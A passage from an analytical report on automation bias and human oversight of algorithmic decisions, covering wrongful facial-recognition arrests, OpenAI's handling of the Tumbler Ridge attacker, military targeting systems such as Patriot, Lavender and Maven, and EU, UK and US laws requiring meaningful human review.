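The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's system, blames "a people problem". It says results are "never 'matches'" and always require independent investigation, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause, according to News From The States.

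An arrest by the sheriff's own deputies is the best evidence for this view, because the software made no mistake. In an undercover operation, a man sent sexual messages to an officer posing as a 13-year-old girl, along with two photographs. The software correctly matched the photographs to a supermarket assistant manager, but the sender had taken them from the manager's Facebook page. WLRN's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that the manager spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his two young children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees.

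The officers needed to find out who controlled the account. Neither more accurate software nor a more careful comparison of the faces would have helped him.

Dillon's case is different because the software and the investigation both contributed to his arrest. A careful investigator could have spared him, but without the software's search no officer would have had any reason to suspect a fisherman at the other end of the state. The false suspects the software returns also tend to be close look-alikes, whom officers and witnesses are least able to reject by sight.

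The "people problem" is also predictable. Jacksonville Beach's written policy described results as "strictly investigative leads", and Florence's required further investigation before an arrest. But Dillon's lawyers say the Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what evidence an officer should find before seeking a warrant. British inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match needs corroboration.

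The *Washington Post* investigated American police use of face recognition in January 2025. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) summarises the investigation as showing that officers "routinely ignore protocol" and arrest the most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology, and "routinely" is not a measured rate. Still, a police force that buys a system knowing that officers elsewhere have misused it in this way can hardly treat the same misuse by one of its detectives as an unforeseeable individual lapse.

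### The known cases and the unknown total

In 2024, the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States. Its count had reached fourteen by April 2026, when it publicised Kimberlee Williams's case. That June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) raised the count to fifteen by adding Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office held for nearly three months over a stolen car. Osorio is not among the fifteen, so the total is at least sixteen. The Florida supermarket manager's case would not count as a false match.

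Other lists are shorter. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

The fourteen people on the ACLU's April list were arrested between 2019 and 2025, at a fairly steady rate of one to three a year, so the rapid growth of the ACLU's count does not show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis in August 2021 became public only in January 2025, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years. More arrests from recent years will probably emerge.

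The count of known wrongful arrests also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows what share of wrongful arrests becomes public. By the middle of 2024, police had run two million searches with the software of one company, Clearview AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one search in 100 leads to an arrest. Two million searches would then produce 200 wrongful arrests if 1% of the arrests were of the wrong person, but only two if one in 10,000 were. A list that grows by two or three cases a year is compatible with either figure.

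The known cases are also a biased sample. They tend to involve people who had a lawyer and could prove where they were. Someone who was at home alone on the night of a crime may be unable to disprove a false match. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale in 2015 after a search that the software rated as low in confidence. Lynch maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but according to the ACLU, the court did not give him enough information about the search to challenge it. He is not on the list of known wrongful arrests, and the published cases may therefore overstate how easily police could have found evidence that cleared the suspect.

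### A flag that reviewers set aside

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. It did not tell the police because its staff saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The staff may have applied this rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. But a rule that requires harm to be both imminent and probable will exclude someone who is likely to become violent but has not yet made definite plans. The fault may therefore lie more in the company's threshold than in its staff's judgement.

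The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the other account only after the police had named her. The company's systems for stopping banned users from returning had missed her. If the systems had recognised her, staff could have reconsidered the case with more evidence, including her return.

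The gaming platform Roblox had also banned her, over a game that simulated a mass shooting, according to CityNews. The police had previously dealt with her family over mental health and firearms, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. OpenAI's staff, who could read her conversations, could not look up that police history, and the police did not know about the conversations. The main value of a referral might have been to combine the two before any officer made a visit.

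British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province's claims include negligence and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. The effect of a call is hard to judge because the police had already been in contact with the family. That history might have led officers to take the warning seriously, but their earlier involvement had not been enough to prevent the attack.

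The cost rule set out earlier assumed that acting on a true alert always prevents the harm. If it does so only with probability q, a referral is worthwhile when

p × q × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Suppose that one in 1,000 users with similar conversations would go on to attack someone, and that police visits would prevent one in five of those attacks. The police would visit about 5,000 harmless users for every attack they prevented. Some people would accept that to save eight lives, and others would see it as mass policing of private conversations. If officers checked their own records first and visited only users whose records worried them, they would visit far fewer harmless people. The company would still have disclosed the conversations of the users they didn't visit.

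OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police, according to DW. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to let officials see the conversations, so outsiders know the company's rule and the outcome but not the messages the staff assessed.

A criminal investigation is under way, and a coroner's inquest is due to follow. Civil lawsuits have multiplied since mediation broke down, with 30 announced in one week, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). These proceedings may reveal what the reviewers read and who overruled whom. To judge whether the threshold was too high in general, investigators would also need to examine cases where OpenAI banned an account without telling the police and the owner never hurt anyone.

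## Military incidents and AI-supported targeting

The crew of an air-defence weapon may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on the radar is hostile, whereas OpenAI's staff had eight months to reconsider the account they had banned. Air-defence crews have worked with automated classification for decades. Some of their worst mistakes came from accepting a wrong classification, but in one of the deadliest, the crew disregarded correct data. Newer military software helps select buildings and people to attack. Its users are not usually responding to an incoming missile, but they may have hundreds of targets to approve in a day.

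### Patriot, the Vincennes and Petrov

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required human approval to fire, and an operator approved an attack on a misidentified radar track.

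In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that several human and machine failures had combined to cause the incidents, and that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. Iraq launched few missiles in 2003 and its air force stayed on the ground, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. With so few real targets, even rare misclassifications could make up a large share of the alerts.

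The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf in July 1988. The ship's AEGIS combat system correctly showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

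It is unclear whether the crew distrusted the computer. Kahn and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information, but in the West Point study Kahn and colleagues wrote that the crew rejected it. Only rejecting it would be algorithm aversion. Someone who misreads a display under stress needs a clearer display or a colleague to check the reading, not more trust in the computer.

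In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his later account, he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, had little confidence in the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, so what is known comes largely from people's recollections years later.

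An instruction to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the airmen whom Patriot misclassified. Had Petrov followed such an instruction, he would have sent a false report of a nuclear attack up the chain of command. He also had information that did not come from the satellites, including the absence of radar detections and his own idea of what an attack would look like. These three cases are famous because of how they ended, so they don't show how often people are right to override a warning system.

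### How the Army and Navy ran similar systems

Patriot and AEGIS have similar automatic functions. Each can identify an approaching object, pick out threats for people to engage, or fire on its own unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared how the two services used these functions:

| | Patriot (US Army) | AEGIS (US Navy) |
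|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | The 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills instead of judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment may malfunction and stressed the operators' responsibility |
| Which way it leaned | Towards the system | Towards the human |
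| Best-known failure | Operators accepted wrong classifications in 2003 | The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data in 1988 |

The Army had a good reason for its default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also made its operators confident in it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues quote, the operators came to react quickly and trust the system without question. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

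The Navy's preference for human judgement did not necessarily make its crews more cautious. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal. Under the 1991 manual, crews were to send aircraft to inspect any contact that failed to answer correctly. If there was no time, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

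The comparison does not show which approach is safer. The failures happened in different wars against different threats, and Kahn and colleagues do not count the occasions when each service's operators correctly fired or held back.

### Lavender and the error rate that commanders accepted

Israel's army used software called Lavender to identify suspected militants during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the software in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised the officers' accounts but could not verify them. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. The list of potential targets reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point.

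The officers said Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. According to the passages in Longreads (2024), one source usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm the person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. The source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

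The 10% error rate probably refers to the people on the list, not to everyone the software scored. Wrongly flagging 10% of Gaza's more than two million people would have produced over 200,000 names. If one in ten of the people on the list was not a militant, it contained about 3,700 mistakes. Checking a target's sex would reveal few of these mistakes. Fortune reports that the system's training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to flag men with similar habits, and confirming that they were male would not reveal the error.

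The army replied that the software's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions about targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed.

In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues dispute the first account more directly, calling the reports of officers deciding on strikes within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. The footnote gives no other figure for how long officers spent on each target.

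The two accounts place responsibility on different people. An officer who is supposed to examine the intelligence but simply follows the software shows automation bias, whereas one who carries out the brief check the army requires, on a list commanders know to be 10% wrong, is following a policy. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting errors automation bias if the officer had no opportunity to find contrary evidence. The accounts overlap, because Abraham himself reported that the army had given sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists.

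Commanders who accept an error rate are judging how bad each kind of error is. Under the rule set out earlier, attacking someone with a 90% chance of being a militant is justified only if killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. People who only just reached the threshold were probably less likely to be militants than the average person on the list, so attacking them implies an even lower ratio. The calculation also leaves out the relatives and neighbours whom a bomb may kill.

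An inquiry could distinguish poor review from a permissive policy by comparing the error rate commanders authorised with the error rate among the targets officers approved. If commanders had accepted 2% but 10% of the targets officers approved were errors, the review would be the likely problem, and better training or more time might help. If both rates were 10%, training officers to be more sceptical would have little effect until commanders changed the policy.

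### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. The user can check the software's label, compare the aircraft and weapons available, order a strike and watch its effects. Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Air Force Times reports that Claude helps rank targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who reads only that draft has no independent evidence that the target is lawful.

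The United States used Maven in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, told Democracy Now! that the total was "not exclusively down to AI".

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). American records still classified the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

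At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a system not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry as of 26 November 2026. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while members of Congress were trying to force its release. The available details come from unnamed officials.

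Those officials told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from many smaller failures. President Trump's administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

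If the officials are right, the Central Command staff made an omission error, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. They were apparently relying on a check that the software did not perform. Airport screeners made a similar mistake about bombs that their detector had missed, although that detector was designed to look for them.

According to Gizmodo, officials had told the New York Times earlier in the year that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error was probably the cause. Both accounts can be correct, because people had classified the building and failed to update its record, and others may then have trusted Maven to find the problem. The FBI agent's mistake about Rahinah Ibrahim spread in much the same way, through software that accurately passed on a false entry.

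Senior officials had also weakened the human checks. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Lawfare describes the strike as the kind of mistake the United States had been working to prevent, although according to the Los Angeles Times it is unclear whether the team's checks would have been enough. Commanders can also ask for a separate test of the intelligence behind a target, but this is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they used it.

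A United Nations fact-finding mission issued the most formal public finding in September. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding. The published conclusion concerns the duty to verify targets, which applies whether or not a military uses AI.

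### How much time each target gets

None of these accounts gives both the number of people who approved targets and the hours they worked, so the actual time per target is unknown. The reported pace still shows how much time a single approving officer would have had. After three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

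| Pace | Average time per target for one officer working without a break |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | less than 86 seconds |
| 300–500 targets a day | 2.9–4.8 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds |

With more people, each decision would get more time. Probasco found that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves, each decision would get 72 seconds. If an analyst, an image specialist, a lawyer and a commander all had to examine every target, each would have an average of 18 seconds per target, slightly less than the 20 seconds in the disputed account of Lavender.

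The figure for the first day of the war probably exaggerates the time pressure, because Central Command prepared those targets beforehand. Rudaw reports an estimate of the work such preparation takes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, but took one person two weeks in 2026. At 40 hours a week, the work per target would have fallen from 52–104 hours to just under five minutes. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's figure may leave out the people who checked the result.

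The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team would have limited its review even if commanders had asked for one. In an eight-hour day, its one remaining member could have spent 29 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, compared with nearly five minutes for the original team of ten. A small team could save time by reviewing only targets near homes, hospitals and schools. It would have needed a source besides the target database, such as a current map, to identify those targets, because the database did not show that the Minab building was a school.

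Faster targeting can also lead to more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a military that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day will hit one about every day. However, the total number of mistakes will not rise if commanders only attack the same targets sooner. In the Iran war, commanders had attacked 13,000 targets within about a month, according to O'Connor. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

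### Whether faster targeting can protect civilians

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target would have three minutes for analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could finish in ten minutes and spend all ten on analysis.

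Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit using Maven reduced the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. By Cukor's figures, that would leave one minute for each target, a third of the time analysts previously had just for thinking about it. His percentages are rough, but they suggest that faster targeting can leave room for better review only up to a point.

Better information could also protect civilians directly, since Maven can show commanders where civilians are. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) accepts that military AI may lead to better-informed decisions but warns of significant risks. The benefit depends partly on the software's accuracy. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions,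 Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor.

Critics believe that approval at this pace becomes a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Hegseth answered such concerns by saying that "humans make decisions". That makes people responsible for the strikes, but it does not show that they had enough time or information to find mistakes.

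The Minab strike provides some evidence for both positions. The building's record had been wrong for about a decade, and slower human work had not corrected it. The Decoder reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old and that the main database dates from the 1980s. Software that compared each target with a public map might have found the school. But the demand for a rapid assault gave people less time to find it themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

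Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing procedures. He thinks checking the results of strikes is more important than settling whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its software has made targeting better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so they do not get them.

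Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already found some inconsistencies. Some Central Command staff reportedly thought they already had such a check. If the function proves generally reliable, staff may examine the records less carefully themselves, as the students in Skitka's flight task did with their gauges.

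## Laws and policies that require human review

American commanders may ask for a separate test of the intelligence behind a target, but they are not required to. Civilian authorities usually have less discretion. Laws in the European Union, Britain and parts of the United States require a person to take part in many decisions that rely on automated output, but most of these laws make exceptions for police, border agencies or armed forces. The laws also differ on how much a person must do for a decision to no longer count as automated.

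### When a decision is "solely automated"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 permits them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their own account, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

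In guidance they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the software proposes. In their view, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, applies when police process data to prevent or investigate crime. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Neither law covers national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states.

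In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in which SCHUFA owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

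The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not directly govern police work, but Article 11 of the directive uses very similar words. A court could apply the same reasoning to a unit that scores travellers for border officers who nearly always follow the score.

A court would learn more from the share of wrong alerts that reviewers rejected than from how often they agreed with the software, because a high rate of agreement does not prove that they defer to it. Officers in the Western Australian trial would have been right to accept nearly every alert, but staff in the airport example who accepted nearly all of theirs could hardly have examined them.

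### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI software and classes many police and border uses as high-risk. One of these is *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance without their active participation, usually by their faces.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions govern what reviewers are able to do, so a force could satisfy them and still employ an operator who upheld every match.

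The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's logs must record who they were. Suppose each person rejects 70% of false matches and confirms 90% of correct ones. If their judgements were independent, adding the second check would reduce the share of false matches that pass from 30% to 9%, and the share of correct matches that pass from 90% to 81%. But two people who compare the same photographs will often make the same mistake, and the Act does not require the second person to have additional evidence.

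The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators can therefore remove the extra check for users who can arrest people or turn them away at a border.

The EU's AI Act bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect solely because of a face match, whether from a live camera or a retrospective search. The rule for live cameras is in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5 also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. The EU has postponed the rule for retrospective searches, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

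Those duties were due to apply to police and border systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use may have longer, as the Act adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

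The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an intelligence service passes its face recognition software to the police for ordinary investigations, the exclusion no longer applies to that use.

### What reviewers of passenger data must do

The EU's directive on passenger name records has required human review since 2016. National units must examine each match "by non-automated means", and police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of automated processing. The Court of Justice ruled on the directive in June 2022, in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, matches had proved wrong on review for at least five out of six people the software identified.

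They then required units to give their staff clear and objective criteria for judging whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether it is free of discrimination. Units must also keep records that let others check whether the processing was lawful. Police must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where relevant, prefer it to the software's.

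Written criteria can also restrain reviewers' own biases. Reviewers with the legal power to overrule software can introduce injustices as well as correct them. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on an algorithm's risk score. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

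The Court also limited which software the units may use. The directive requires them to screen passengers against criteria set in advance, and the Court held that this rules out machine-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. That wording does not clearly cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze. But the Court also objected that people might be unable to explain why an opaque program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective legal remedy. This objection also applies to a frozen model if its results are equally hard to explain.

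### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. Police rely on common law, data protection and human rights legislation, codes of practice and their own policies. POST reports that by March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, and the government planned a national rollout.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the general rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what evidence they must see, but ministers can define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

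The Home Office claims that facial recognition is not automated decision-making because an officer is present. Under the 2025 Act, the officer's presence would not settle the question, because a court would have to consider whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

The Act also relaxed the law in one respect, by allowing police to make significant decisions using software alone if they tell the person, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. However, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identify someone, need the person's consent or legal authority.

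Police can dispense with the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Someone whom the software has wrongly flagged therefore gets human review after the decision instead of before it.

Britain's intelligence services are subject to a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have intervened but never did.

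Before these changes, the leading British judgment on facial recognition had already considered how effective an officer's check is as a safeguard. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds. The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was deficient. It had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although its legal duty to promote equality required it to.

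South Wales Police had argued that an officer always examined a match before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted that this safeguard was important but held that it could not replace an investigation of the software, and observed that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. In 2025, the Home Office responded to its laboratory's findings of bias by pointing to two visual checks, a safeguard that the court had already found insufficient for the equality duty. South Wales Police had used its cameras openly, although POST describes the 2020 ruling as one about covert use.

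The government later consulted on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition, and the consultation closed in February 2026. POST calls the existing rules a patchwork and reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants a comprehensive law with clear limits. The ICO supports more specific duties in legislation, provided they add to data protection law rather than replace it. It also wants every police force to test routinely for bias in the technology and the make-up of its watchlists. The judges derived this duty from general equality law, and a statute could state it explicitly.

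### If the reviewer deferred to the software

A decision may be unlawful if the reviewer simply follows a machine, but the legal route for challenging it depends on the country and the claim. Kazim and Tomlinson examine how British judges might respond to such decisions in judicial review, the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of a public body's decision. When their article appeared in 2023, courts had not yet applied any of the principles it discusses to automation bias.

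Officials must not *fetter their discretion*, which means they must not give up a choice that the law entrusts to them. An official who follows a recommendation without thinking about it may have done so. Officials also have a duty of inquiry, which requires them to take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts, and they must take relevant considerations into account. If a traveller produced a passport showing that she was not the person on a watchlist, and the officer relied on the match without considering the passport, she could challenge that failure without having to prove anything about the officer's state of mind.

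Proving that officials as a group have become too dependent on a system is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson expect that kind of automation bias to develop gradually and be most visible in data on how often officials depart from the software's advice. Governments often do not collect or publish such data, so a claimant might be unable to show a pattern even if one existed. British police records of rejected face matches have the same defect.

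Someone suing over an arrest would usually bring a different claim, false imprisonment, in which the police must justify the detention. In England and Wales, the arresting officer must have genuinely suspected the person and had reasonable grounds for doing so. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that officers must form their own suspicion and cannot rely on a superior's bare instruction to arrest. However, the Court of Appeal accepted in *Hough* (2001) that an entry in the police's national computer could provide reasonable grounds. The entry in that case warned that someone in a car might be armed.

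An officer who honestly trusts a false match therefore meets the first condition, and the dispute is about the second. Police could cite *Hough* and argue that officers may rely on official systems. A claimant could reply that the computer entry in that case was about a particular person, while a face search through millions of photographs is expected to return people other than the one sought. He could add that police rules classify the result as intelligence. His case would be stronger if, like Alvi Choudhury, he had offered evidence that he was elsewhere.

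Under American law, strong automation bias could help to excuse an officer even if it contributed to the arrest. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a warrant is invalid if the officer knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in the application and the remaining facts do not establish probable cause. Lower courts apply a similar test to omissions. Robert Dillon's lawyers allege that kind of misconduct. If the investigator left out the contrary evidence only because the software's score had convinced him and he carelessly thought the rest unimportant, Dillon would find it harder to prove recklessness.

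Under EU law, a court that followed the reasoning in SCHUFA could hold that an agency's decisions were automated if its staff had routinely deferred to a score. The agency would then need a law authorising those decisions. The claimant would not have to show that any individual officer had been dishonest or careless.

### American rules for agencies and arrests

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, governs how federal civilian agencies use AI. It applies special requirements to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This test is broader than the European one, which uses the word "solely", because software can be a principal basis for a decision that a person also considers. The memorandum presumes that several police uses, including identifying criminal suspects, are high-impact.

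Agencies had a year to meet the requirements. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight suited to the use, and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum excludes national security systems and does not bind the state and local police who made the known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches.

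Those police follow state and local rules, where they exist:

- In Washington State, police may not use a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. Decisions with legal effects also need "meaningful human review", by someone with training and the authority to change the decision.
- In Maryland, a law in force since October 2024 also forbids sole reliance on a result, and police must support it with additional, independently obtained evidence. Three Maryland counties had issued the warrants against Kimberlee Williams before this law existed.
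- In Virginia, police may not include a match in a sworn application for a search or arrest warrant. Defendants may still use a match as evidence of innocence.

A rule against relying solely on a software match has a weakness, because police can claim to have a second piece of evidence if a witness picks the software's candidate from a lineup. Washington's wording seems to allow this. Maryland requires independent evidence, which gives a defence lawyer grounds to object. Detroit addresses the problem directly by banning arrests based only on such lineups.

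Virginia's rule prevents a judge from being swayed by a figure such as the 93% in Dillon's case. But it may also leave the judge unaware of how police found the suspect, as happened with the applications in the Osorio and Cleveland cases.

### Human judgment over weapons

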